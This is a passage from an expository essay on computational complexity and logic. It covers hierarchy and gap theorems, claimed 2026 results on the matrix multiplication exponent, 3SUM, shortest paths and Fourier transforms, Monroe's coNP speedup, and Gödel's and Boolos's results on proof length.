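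A similar result holds for transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A model that uses chain of thought writes intermediate symbols one at a time before it answers, and each symbol counts as a step. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) studied idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. They proved that these transformers can solve more yes-or-no problems in r(n)^(1+ε) steps than in r(n) steps, for any ε > 0 and any well-behaved r(n) of at least n. For example, they can solve more problems in n^1.1 steps than in n steps.

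Diagonalization could not be applied directly to transformers, because it is unclear how one transformer would read a description of another and simulate it. The proof instead uses simulations between transformers and Turing machines. A transformer needs about t steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine needs about t² steps to simulate t steps of a transformer. Together with the time hierarchy theorem for Turing machines, these bounds show that transformers can compute more in n³ steps than in n steps.

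Padding shows that more problems can be solved in n^1.1 steps than in n, just as more can be solved in n³. Suppose instead that the same problems could be solved in n steps as in n^1.1. Take any problem that can be solved in n^1.2 steps, and add filler symbols to each input until its size is N, about n^1.09. The same number of steps is now only N^1.1, so by assumption N steps are enough, and the original problem can be solved in at most n^1.1. The same problems could therefore be solved in n^1.1 steps as in n^1.2. Repeating the argument extends this to n^1.3, n^1.4 and eventually n³, which contradicts the fact that more problems can be solved in n³ steps than in n.

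### An ordinary problem with a proven limit

D's problem is artificial, and theorists have rarely transferred the hierarchy theorem to a problem that people already wanted to solve. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (Majumdar, 2026) does so for a standard problem in checking software. The input describes a machine with finitely many states and a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item added last. Such machines are a common model of programs with recursive calls. The task is to decide whether the machine can get from one given state to another, starting and ending with an empty stack.

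Majumdar proved that no multitape Turing machine can solve this problem in N^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0, where N is the size of the input. The proof encodes a computation of T steps as a stack machine of size about √T. If a program could solve the problem in N^1.9 steps, it would give the result of the T-step computation in about T^0.95 steps. Such a speedup for every sufficiently long computation would contradict the hierarchy theorem. AI models found much of the proof. GPT-6.1 Sol proved a weaker bound of N^(3/2) by itself, and after the researchers understood and simplified that proof, GPT-6.2 Astra found the technique that gives N². The best known programs take roughly N³ steps, so the exponent could be anywhere from 2 to 3.

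Many other limits in the field rested on assumptions. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the hypothesis, the number of steps that any program for 3-SAT needs grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ > 0. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published programs that refute this. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(n/√log n)), where O stands for an unspecified constant factor, and extends the saving to every nondeterministic multitape machine. Majumdar points out that earlier lower bounds derived from the hypothesis are now void. No new program can void the hierarchy theorem or Majumdar's bound, because their proofs assume nothing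 about which programs exist.

### Tasks that are hard on almost every input

The hierarchy theorem guarantees only that each program within the smaller budget fails on at least one input to D's problem. The problem is easy on many inputs. For example, if the input describes a machine that halts after one step, D finds the answer almost immediately.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft's stricter diagonal construction removes this weakness by contradicting every program that is fast on infinitely many inputs. For any computable f, it gives a yes-or-no function that every program needs more than f(n) steps to compute on all but finitely many inputs n. Giving a program a longer table of stored answers only moves the point beyond which this holds. Past that point, no input is easy enough for the program to finish within a budget of f(n) steps.

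Blum's theorem does not weaken this guarantee, because functions without a fastest program can have such lower bounds too. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee includes no estimate of how often a fast program gives wrong answers. A program that always answers 0 is fast and may be right on many inputs. It must be wrong on infinitely many, because if it made only finitely many mistakes, adding a table of corrections would produce a fast, correct program, which the guarantee rules out.

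It also gives no estimate of how much further we must raise the budget before the task becomes possible. Whatever increase we choose in advance, it will be too small for some budgets.

### The gap theorem

A budget permits a function if some program that computes it stays within the budget on all but finitely many inputs. Trakhtenbrot in 1967 and Borodin in 1969 independently discovered the gap theorem. For any computable function r with r(m) > m, such as r(m) = 2^m, there is a computable, increasing budget t such that t and r(t) permit exactly the same functions.

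Hartmanis and Hopcroft choose t one input at a time, starting with t(1) = 1. To find t(n), they try the whole numbers above t(n − 1) in order and stop at the first m for which no program from 1 to n − 1 takes more than m but at most r(m) steps on input n.

Suppose that r(m) = 2^m, that t(4) = 4, and that on input 5 the first three programs take 6, 50 and 10^20 steps, while the fourth never halts. The search for t(5) goes like this:

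| Candidate m | 2^m | Running time in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 50 |
| 7 to 49 | 128 or more | 50 |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | none |

So t(5) = 50. Each of the four programs takes either at most 50 steps on input 5 or more than a million billion.

The search ends at the latest when m reaches the longest running time among the programs that halt on n, because the remaining programs never halt. We don't have to know which programs halt, because we can test each candidate m by running every program for r(m) steps.

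Now suppose that program i stays within r(t(n)) on all but finitely many inputs. For every n above i, the search chose t(n) so that the program's running time is not between t(n) and r(t(n)). The same program, unchanged, therefore runs within t(n) on all but finitely many inputs. Since the proof needs only Blum's axioms, the result also holds for memory.

### Why practical budgets have no such gaps

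With r(m) = 2^m, the larger budget far exceeds t × log t, but the hierarchy theorem does not contradict the gap theorem, because t is not the running time of any program. Suppose a program halted after exactly t(n) steps on every input n. Adding one idle step would give a program that takes t(n) + 1 steps, which is inside the gap on every input. But no program's running time can be in the gap on more than finitely many inputs.

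Computing t(n) also takes more than 2^t(n) steps for infinitely many n. Otherwise, some program would compute t(n) within 2^t(n) steps on all large inputs and, because of the gap, would finish within t(n) steps. We could then make the program count down from t(n) before halting, so that it ran for slightly more than t(n) steps, which the gap rules out. Anyone enforcing the budget t would therefore sometimes need far more steps to compute the limit than the limit allows.

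Allender, Loui and Regan, however, say in *Complexity Classes* that gaps cannot occur at any time bound "anyone would ever be interested in". The function n + 1 is a running time, and so are sums, products and powers of running times, and exponentials such as 2^T, where T is a running time. Up to a constant factor, this covers every polynomial that could serve as a budget. A budget enforced by a counter on the machine itself is also a running time, since the counter halts when the budget runs out.

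Hartmanis and Hopcroft extend this to every complexity measure. For each measure, one fixed way of enlarging budgets always admits new functions, provided the original budget is the running time (or other cost) of some program. McCreight and Meyer's naming theorem makes the exceptions look even less important. It provides a list of well-behaved budgets that together define every class of functions that any computable budget defines, and a single rule for enlarging the budgets on this list always admits new functions. However, Constable showed that there can still be huge gaps below the budgets on such a list, so cutting a budget drastically may not exclude any functions.

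Blum's theorem is also compatible with the hierarchy theorem, even though for some functions every program has a far faster replacement. The hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problem needs nearly all of the larger budget, but other problems with programs of that running time may need much less. The blog Computational Complexity explains the compatibility by saying that the running times involved are not of the kind the hierarchy theorem requires. That can't be the whole explanation, because some functions with speedup take only rows of ones as inputs, and the running times of their programs do meet the requirement.

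### The fast and the slow computer

Hartmanis and Hopcroft also apply the gap theorem to their two imaginary computers, one enormously fast and the other performing one operation every hundred years. For functions with enough speedup, the fast computer has no advantage in the long run, because the slow computer has a better program for each of the fast computer's programs. The gap theorem shows that the slow computer can keep up even without better programs.

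As before, let H(T) be the most seconds the slow computer needs to run the translation of a program that takes T seconds on the fast one. Choose an r that is larger than H, and let t be a budget in seconds with a gap up to r(t) on the slow computer. If a program finishes within t(n) seconds on the fast computer, its translation finishes within H(t(n)) seconds on the slow one, which is less than r(t(n)). Because of the gap, the translation must then finish within t(n) seconds on all large inputs. The fast computer can also do whatever the slow one does, and sooner. So both computers compute the same functions within this budget.

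There are infinitely many budgets like this, but they are as strange as the others in the gap theorem. On every large input, each program either has a translation that finishes within the budget on the slow computer or exceeds it on the fast one.

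## Do ordinary problems such as matrix multiplication have a fastest method?

Blum built his functions solely to have no fastest program, and Monroe (2011), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, calls them unnatural for that reason. For most problems that people want to solve, nobody knows whether the best known program can be beaten. Faster programs keep appearing, but that does not prove speedup, because a good enough lower bound could still show that some program is the fastest. Blum's functions can have no such bound, because every program for them has a faster one.

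Very large speedups are impossible for many everyday problems, such as matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, here with n rows and n columns. To multiply two matrices, we pair each row of the first with each column of the second, multiply their matching entries and add the products. This school method computes n² sums of n products each, so it takes fewer than 2n³ operations. Suppose every program had a replacement that took only the square root of its time. The replacement for the school method would take fewer than 1.5 × n^1.5 operations, which is too few even to write down the n² results.

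A similar argument applies to any problem that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input size. Every program has to read its input, which limits how much faster any program can be than the known one. But smaller speedups could still be possible, such as an endless series of programs, each faster than the last by a factor of log log n. Monroe reports that some theorists suspected a slight speedup of this kind for matrix multiplication and whole-number multiplication, citing a private communication from Blum. They suspected this partly because people had already found so many methods, about 18 for matrices and 13 for whole numbers.

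### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The school method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with eight multiplications, two for each of the four results. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Let the first matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second the rows (e, f) and (g, h). In this notation, the seven products that Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, write out are:

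- S₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- S₂ = (c + d)e
- S₃ = a(f − h)
- S₄ = d(g − e)
- S₅ = (a + b)h
- S₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- S₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is S₁ + S₄ − S₅ + S₇ and S₃ + S₅, and the bottom row is S₂ + S₄ and S₁ − S₂ + S₃ + S₆. For instance, S₃ + S₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is the correct top right entry.

This takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is a poor way to multiply matrices of four numbers. But the formulas never swap the two factors in a multiplication, so they still work if the letters stand for matrices. We can cut a matrix with 1,024 rows into four blocks of 512 rows each and treat the blocks as a, b, c and d. The 14 extra additions of blocks then require about 3.7 million additions of numbers, while the multiplication of blocks that they save would have required 134 million multiplications of numbers by the school method.

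We can multiply the blocks in the same way, and continue until only single numbers are left. For 1,024 rows, this takes ten rounds of halving and 7^10 multiplications, about 282 million. The school method takes 8^10, about 1.07 billion. For n rows, the number of operations grows like n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81.

### An exponent that no identity reaches

Strassen's formulas are an example of an identity, a fixed recipe that multiplies k-by-k matrices with m products. Applying such an identity recursively multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n^(log m / log k) operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest exponent of n that methods can get arbitrarily close to.

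Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that any identity of Strassen's kind can be used to get another with a smaller exponent. So no such identity is the best, as Monroe notes, and their exponents can approach ω but never reach it. The theorem holds whatever the value of ω is, which nobody knew for 57 years.

The best upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, fell from 2.81 to about 2.371 by 2024. In early October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. This proof was indirect, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, notes that the proof doesn't give a matrix size at which the saving would appear. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave explicit programs that take about n^(9/4 + γ) operations for any γ > 0.

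*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that the ingredients of OpenAI's argument could not give anything below 9/4, but left open whether a different argument could. Many theorists expected ω to be 2, the lowest possible value because the product has n² entries. On 24 November OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the proof assumes that a better method exists and uses it to compress certain networks of simple operations repeatedly, until they are smaller than a separate theorem allows. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised that a lower bound above 2 had been proved than by its value, because he had thought that such a proof might be nearly as hard as separating P from NP.

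According to Maier, OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for each size of matrix. A circuit that multiplies n-by-n matrices must perform at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, however many additions it uses. For matrices with 1,024 rows, that is about 2.97 million. An older bound of about 2.5n² gave 2.62 million, and it is still higher for matrices with fewer than 625 rows.

Suppose ω were exactly 9/4. An identity for 16-by-16 matrices with 512 products would have an exponent of ω, since 16^(9/4) = 2^9 = 512. By Coppersmith and Winograd's theorem, no identity has an exponent as low as ω, so every identity of this size would need at least 513 products. Strassen's identity, applied recursively four times, uses 2,401.

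Matrix multiplication can have a best program even though it has no best identity, because a program can change identities as the matrices grow. It can start with Strassen's, switch to one with exponent 2.3 once n is large enough for the lower exponent to outweigh the larger constant factor, later switch to one with exponent 2.26, and so on. Its running time eventually falls below n^(9/4 + γ) for every γ > 0, so on large enough matrices it beats every program that uses a single identity. This works because a program can list the identities and check each by algebra. The same method fails for Blum's functions because no program can list all the correct programs for them.

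The exponent is unaffected by factors that grow more slowly than every positive power of n, such as log n. A slight speedup of the kind Monroe mentions could therefore still exist just above n^(9/4), but the long series of falling exponents is no longer evidence for it, because those exponents were approaching a fixed limit that nobody had yet found.

### Two hypotheses that failed

Some running times had gone unimproved for so long that theorists began to treat them as limits. One was the roughly n² steps that the textbook method takes to solve 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero. The method sorts the numbers. Then, for each number x, it looks for two others that add up to −x by moving one pointer up from the smallest number and another down from the largest. This takes at most about n moves for each x, so about n² in total. Another was the roughly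 n³ steps that textbook methods take to solve the all-pairs shortest paths problem, which asks for the length of the shortest route between every two of n places.

The 3SUM hypothesis was that no program solves 3SUM in n^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0, and the shortest paths hypothesis was that none solves shortest paths in n^(3−ε) steps. Theorists derived lower bounds for dozens of other problems from these assumptions. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both, with programs that take n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for shortest paths. Anthropic's model Claude had discovered the central algorithm, which they simplified and strengthened.

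The algorithm computes only some of the N² entries in the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix. If N²/√D entries are wanted, computing them one at a time takes about N²√D operations, and computing the whole product with the best earlier methods takes slightly more than N². The new algorithm uses a recursive identity, as Strassen's method does, but skips every branch of the recursion that contributes to none of the wanted entries. Each entry depends on many branches, and different entries depend on different ones, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams proved that the wanted entries share enough branches to bring the total down to about N²/D^0.063 operations, if D is small compared with N.

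Theorists had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this form. They did this to argue that the wanted-results problem must be hard, since a fast method for it would give fast methods for the other two. Once a fast method existed, the same translations could be used with it to solve 3SUM and shortest paths quickly.

The gains over the textbook methods are tiny at any realistic size:

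| Problem | Steps before | Steps now | Gain before constants | Size at which time halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 2.2% for n = 10^12 | about 10^376 |
| Shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% for n = 10^6 | about 10^602 |

When n is a trillion, the saving is a factor of n^0.0008 = 10^0.0096, or about 1.022. The constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", would far outweigh this gain of about 2 per cent.

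The proven lower bounds of n² and n³ for these problems applied only to restricted kinds of program. The 3SUM bound covers programs that learn about the numbers only by testing sums of up to three of them, each first multiplied by a constant. The new programs also do arithmetic on remainders, so the bound does not apply to them, just as the bound for sorting does not apply to programs that use numbers as positions in a table.

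Other people improved the results within days. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) found a method for 3SUM that uses the binary digits of the numbers. If two numbers have no 1s in the same position, adding them combines their 1s, as in 101 + 010 = 111. Finding two such numbers with a given sum then becomes a problem about combining sets, which already had a simple, fast method. Most pairs share a 1 in some position, so the program scrambles the numbers at random many times, until any solution is likely to have appeared in the required form. The same idea gives faster programs for finding five, seven or any larger odd number of numbers with a given sum, which the first method could not do.

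Nobody has yet proved a lower bound for 3SUM that rules out further improvements. Its true exponent could be anywhere from 1, the exponent for just reading the numbers, to 1.9992. Nobody has found a best program for 3SUM or proved that none exists.

### Below n log n

The Fourier transform takes n measurements of a signal, such as a sound, and computes how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Each result is a weighted sum of all the measurements, so the direct method takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log n. Programs for multiplying very long whole numbers use Fourier transforms. In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that two numbers of n binary digits can be multiplied in about n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved this fifty years later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*.

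People generally thought n log n was the best possible running time for both problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published faster methods for both. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, wrote that the old bound had been "widely believed to be optimal", whereas most of OpenAI's other results had at least been expected to be true.

The gain for whole numbers was extremely small. Big O Speedrun, a website that records the falling bounds, lists OpenAI's first method at n × (log n)^(1−δ) steps, where δ is about 1.6 × 10^−55. Halving the number of steps would require a log n of about 2 to the power of 6 × 10^54. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of these results.

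People then competed to raise δ for the Fourier transform. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, reached 0.0030201659, which was 5.9 × 10^−9 more than the figure they started from. They kept the same basic circuit but combined more copies of it, using the 11,640th power of the construction instead of the 7,760th. They also calculated that this circuit cannot raise δ above about 0.003020165977. Higher powers bring δ closer to that limit but also affect the constant factor hidden in the bound. These improvements do not show that the Fourier transform has an endless chain of slightly better programs.

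On 24 November, OpenAI proved a far larger saving and a lower bound that nearly matches it. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the model of computation as a linear circuit. Each gate takes two values that the circuit already has, multiplies each by any constant and adds the results. Methods are measured by the number of gates they use. In this model, the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times n × √(log n) gates, and n × (log n)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough for every ε > 0. This result replaces an optimum that people had accepted for sixty years with a proven one. As with matrix multiplication, methods are only known to get arbitrarily close to the optimal exponent, so a slight speedup may still be possible.

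For a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Ignoring constants, the new circuits could reduce the work by a factor of up to about 4.5, while Yao and Liu's method reduces it by less than 1 per cent. But Yao and Liu's model counts the work of preparing the constants, and the circuit model does not. Maier expects practical software to keep using the fast Fourier transform. Its real running time depends heavily on moving data, which the linear circuit model also leaves out.

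A 1973 theorem by Jacques Morgenstern gave the belief in n log n some support. It shows that the Fourier transform needs about n log n gates if no constant in the circuit is larger than one. The new circuits use larger constants, so his theorem is still true, but a step limit derived from it would have been wrong for circuits in general. The new lower bound also does not settle how fast Turing machines can multiply whole numbers, because Turing machines are not linear circuits.

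### When a small gain implies a large one

Although a tiny saving mattered little in itself in these examples, it would matter a great deal in one area of machine learning theory. There, a learning algorithm must work out an unknown yes-or-no function of n bits, given only that some circuit of moderate size computes it. The algorithm may query the function on any inputs, and must then produce a rule that agrees with the function on most inputs. Brute force means querying nearly all of the 2^n inputs.

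Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, call a learner non-trivial if it is faster than brute force by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n, even if the rule it produces is right only slightly more often than a coin toss. They proved that if polynomial-size circuits in a typical class have such a learner, then for any ε > 0 they also have a highly accurate one that takes about 2^(n^ε) steps. With n = 10,000 and ε = 1/2, and ignoring constants, the time would fall from nearly 2^10,000 steps to about 2^100.

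This result is called the Speedup Lemma, and it can also be used to prove limits. Under certain assumptions from cryptography, circuits with threshold gates, a common class, cannot be learned in 2^(n^ε) steps when ε is small enough. The lemma then implies that brute force is nearly the best method for that class, because even a modest improvement on it would make learning that fast possible.

Oliveira and Santhanam contrast the lemma with Blum's theorem, which relies on an artificial function, and with linear speedup, which depends on the machine. They knew of no other unconditional speedup of this form for a natural class of problems. But the lemma applies only if a non-trivial learner exists. Once a class has learners that run in 2^(n^ε) steps for every ε, applying the lemma again gives no further speedup, so it does not produce an endless chain of faster programs.

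### A natural problem that may have no best program

Monroe's own candidate for a natural speedup comes from logic. The speedup would be larger than every polynomial, but it would hold only infinitely often, not almost everywhere.

His problem is to confirm, given a nondeterministic machine N, an input x and a row of t ones, that no series of choices makes N accept x within t steps. The obvious method tries every series of choices, and the number of series grows exponentially with t. A program solves the problem if it answers yes exactly when no series makes N accept x within t steps; if some series does, the program may run forever.

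This problem is connected with the best-known question in the field, whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class of problems whose no answers have such proofs. Monroe's problem is in coNP because a series of choices that makes N accept is a short proof of a no answer. It is also coNP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time program for it would give one for every problem in coNP.

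His condition is that for every program M for this problem, there is some machine N′ and input x′ such that no series of choices, of any length, leads N′ to accept x′, and M's running time on this pair grows faster than every power of t.

If the condition holds, no program is the best. Given M, we can write a new program that immediately answers yes to questions about N′ and x′ and runs M on all others. The new program is correct, and for large t it is faster than M by more than any polynomial on the questions about N′ and x′. But it is slow on questions about some other pair, so we can improve it in the same way, and repeat this without end.

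Monroe modelled this on a fact about computability. Any program that lists only machines that never halt will miss at least one. We can add the missing machine, but the longer list will still miss another.

The converse also holds. If the condition fails, some program M* takes only polynomial time on each pair of a machine and an input, though the power may differ from pair to pair. We can then build a best program, up to a polynomial. It runs many programs side by side, as Levin search does, but it cannot check a yes that comes without a proof. Before it accepts a program's answer, it therefore checks that the program gives no false yes on any short question. A nondeterministic machine can look for a false yes by guessing a question and a series of choices that refutes the answer. If the program is correct, this machine never accepts, and M* can confirm that in polynomial time.

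So Monroe's problem has a superpolynomial speedup exactly when the condition holds, and in that case every known coNP-complete problem has one too. One of these is recognising tautologies, which are formulas built from "and", "or" and "not" that are true whatever values their variables take.

The condition is also equivalent to the claim that no optimal propositional proof system exists. A propositional proof system is a polynomial-time program that turns strings into tautologies and can produce every tautology from some string, which counts as its proof. A system is optimal if, for every other system, a polynomial-time program can translate that system's proofs into its own.

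Each of these statements implies that P differs from NP, because all of them fail if P equals NP. In that case coNP also equals P, so one program solves Monroe's problem in polynomial time and has no weak spot. An optimal proof system would also exist, because a program could check in polynomial time whether a formula is a tautology, so every tautology could serve as its own proof. To translate a proof from another system, we would run that system on the proof and take the tautology it produces.

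Nobody has proved the condition. Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that there is no optimal proof system, and Monroe counts the parallel with machines that never halt as weak evidence. The subexponential simulation of nondeterministic machines that appeared in 2026 beats brute force on every pair, so the intuition that M must resort to brute force on some pair is no longer quite right. But the simulation still takes more than polynomial time, which is all the condition requires. Aaronson now expects a proof soon that P differs from NP, but such a proof would not establish the condition, which implies that P differs from NP but does not follow from it.

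Small changes to the task can restore a best program. If the program has to find a solution that can be checked, Levin search is optimal up to a constant factor. Monroe also cites a result by Hirsch and Itsykson that recognising tautologies has a best program, up to a polynomial slowdown, if programs may make random choices and sometimes accept formulas that are not tautologies.

### A proven speedup for logical theories

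For some harder problems, we can prove an infinitely-often speedup without relying on unproven conjectures. A logical theory is decidable if a program can determine which of its sentences are true. One example is the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which includes sentences such as "every number is y + y or y + y + 1 for some y".

In the early 1970s, Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer developed a method for describing very long computations in very short sentences. In the arithmetic of addition, a sentence of about n symbols can express that a given program accepts its input within 2^(2^(cn)) steps, where c is a small positive constant. Let M be any program that decides this theory. We can write a program D that does the following on the number n:

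1. Write the sentence s(n), "D accepts n within the limit".
2. Run M on s(n), leaving just enough time to finish within the limit.
3. If M answers "false", accept. If M answers "true" or has not finished, reject.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets D refer to its own text. If M ever finished in time, D would make M's answer wrong, which is impossible because M is always right. So M never finishes in time, D rejects every number, and all the sentences s(n) are false.

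We now know that infinitely many sentences on which M is extremely slow are false. A new program can recognise these sentences by their form, answer "false" and pass everything else to M. On the sentences s(n), it takes about as long as reading them, whereas M takes a doubly exponential number of steps. This construction works for any M and can be repeated on the new program. No such construction exists for large speedups of Blum's kind, because the faster program must be faster on all but finitely many inputs.

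The theory itself cannot have a large speedup of Blum's kind because it contains infinitely many easy sentences, such as those of the form "A or not A". A program can recognise these in little more time than it takes to read them, and no other program can be much faster on them. Blum's functions do not have infinitely many easy cases, but Monroe's problem does, for example machines that halt without accepting after one step, and so do most problems that people have found a use for.

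## Can stronger axioms shorten a chain of reasoning?

Suppose an agent accepts a conclusion only if it has a formal proof of at most a million symbols. Whether such a proof exists depends on the agent's axioms, not on its computer. Adding an axiom can shorten the proofs of some conclusions that already followed from the old axioms, bringing them from far over the limit to within it. Kurt Gödel announced a theorem of this kind in 1936, three decades before Blum's.

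A limit on proof length needs a unit, just as a limit on computing steps does. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák, 1998) treats the number of symbols in a proof as the counterpart of running time. The number of lines is a looser measure because a single line can hold a very long formula. Below, length means the number of symbols unless stated otherwise.

### Gödel's theorem

Gödel compared systems of arithmetic of different orders. First-order arithmetic can express statements about all numbers, second-order arithmetic adds statements about all sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds statements about all sets of those sets, and so on. Each system proves everything the previous one proves, and more.

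Ketland states the theorem in *Some more curious inferences* (2005). For any order and any computable function g, infinitely many sentences provable at that order have a shortest proof there longer than g(l), where l is the length of the sentence's shortest proof one order higher. For example, g(l) could be a tower of l twos. Gödel wrote that moving up one order shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

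Gödel measured length in steps of reasoning and never published a proof of his speedup theorem. According to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Mostowski in 1952 and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in 1971 proved the version for symbols. The first publicly known proof for steps appeared in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994). It shows that, for some fixed k, infinitely many sentences have proofs of at most k steps in the stronger system, while the number of steps they need in the weaker system grows without limit. This cannot happen with symbols, because a finite alphabet allows only finitely many proofs of at most k symbols.

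### Why no computable function limits the gain

Van Emde Boas traces the theorem to a short lemma about programs. Let S be a formal system, α a sentence that S cannot prove, and S + α the system with α added as an axiom. We can treat each system as a program that halts on exactly the sentences it proves. Its running time on a sentence is the length of that sentence's shortest proof.

Suppose some computable function R limited the gain, so that every theorem of S with a proof of l symbols in S + α had a proof of at most R(l) symbols in S. We could then list all the sentences that S + α proves and S does not:

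1. Go through the proofs in S + α in order of length.
2. When a proof of l symbols gives a new theorem, check every possible proof in S of up to R(l) symbols.
3. If none of them proves the theorem, add it to the list.

If R failed for only finitely many theorems, we could raise it enough to cover them. So by the lemma, no computable R limits the gain if no program can list the sentences that only the stronger system proves.

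No program can list exactly the theorems of S + α that S cannot prove. For any sentence φ, S + α proves "α or φ", and S proves it exactly when S + not-α proves φ. With such a list, we could wait for "α or φ" to appear either there or among the theorems of S, and so decide whether S + not-α proves φ, which no program can do for every φ.

The theorem therefore holds whenever S + not-α is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell for every sentence whether the system proves it. *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* (Carl, 2014) attributes this condition to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. If S contains ordinary arithmetic, any new axiom α satisfies the condition. Since S cannot prove α, S + not-α is consistent, and every consistent system that contains arithmetic and has a computable list of axioms is undecidable.

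The sentences in this argument are not very interesting, since "α or φ" has a short proof only because α is now an axiom. In *Long and short proofs*, Calude and Staiger (2022) warn that a theorem with a long proof is not necessarily important.

A better example is adding "S is consistent" to S as an axiom. Let C(n) be the sentence "S has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer". With the new axiom, C(n) follows in a few lines. S can also prove C(n) for each n without the axiom, but Buss reports that the shortest proof has between about n/(log n)² and n symbols, up to constant factors. For n = 10^100, a number with only 333 binary digits, the lower bound is about 10^95 symbols.

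### Differences from Blum's speedup

Blum's faster programs compute the same function as the programs they replace, but a stronger system halts on more sentences than the weaker one, so it is a program for a different task. Van Emde Boas concludes that speedup in logic is much simpler than Blum's speedup.

The gain also appears only infinitely often. Sentences of the form "A or not A" already have short proofs in the weaker system, so no new axiom can shorten those proofs much. But the same new axiom works for every computable g, while in Blum's theorem we have to choose r before f. This is possible because S is undecidable. If a program could decide which sentences S proves, we could compute the lengths of their shortest proofs, and some computable g would limit the gain.

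A new axiom can shorten proofs even if it adds no theorems in the original language. Ketland gives the example of ACA₀, which extends Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order system, with certain sets of numbers. ACA₀ proves no new sentences about numbers alone, but its proofs can be vastly shorter. In this case, a computable function limits the gain. To compute the limit for proofs of l symbols, we list all ACA₀ proofs of that length that end in a sentence about numbers, search for a proof of each sentence in Peano arithmetic, and take the length of the longest proof we find. The search always succeeds because Peano arithmetic proves all these sentences.

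Monroe regards the conjecture that no optimal propositional proof system exists as the counterpart of Gödel's theorem for tautologies.

### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987, the philosopher George Boolos published a short argument whose validity is easy to see in second-order logic and physically impossible to prove in first-order logic. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out in full. With ordinary numerals in place of Boolos's symbols, the premises are:

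1. f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2 for every x.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)) for every n and x.
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5), because each row of f repeats the operation of the row before:

| Row | Formula | Values for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
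| f(1, x) | 2x | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2^x | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| f(3, x) | a tower of x twos | 2, 4, 16, 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | repeated towers | 2, 4, 65,536, a tower of 65,536 twos |

The obvious first-order proof reduces f(5, 5) to 1 + 1 + ... + 1 and applies premise 5 once for each addition. Lemmas can shorten it, but Boolos proved that in an ordinary textbook system of first-order logic, any proof has at least f(4, 4) symbols, an exponential tower of 65,536 twos.

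The second-order proof never works out f(5, 5). Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. An axiom of second-order logic called comprehension guarantees that N exists, since it provides a set for every condition we can write down. The proof then runs as follows:

- N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
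- Call n good if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. The number 1 is good. By premise 1, f(1, 1) = 2, which is in N, and by premise 2, if f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, x + 1). The set of all x for which f(1, x) is in N is therefore inductive, so it includes all of N.
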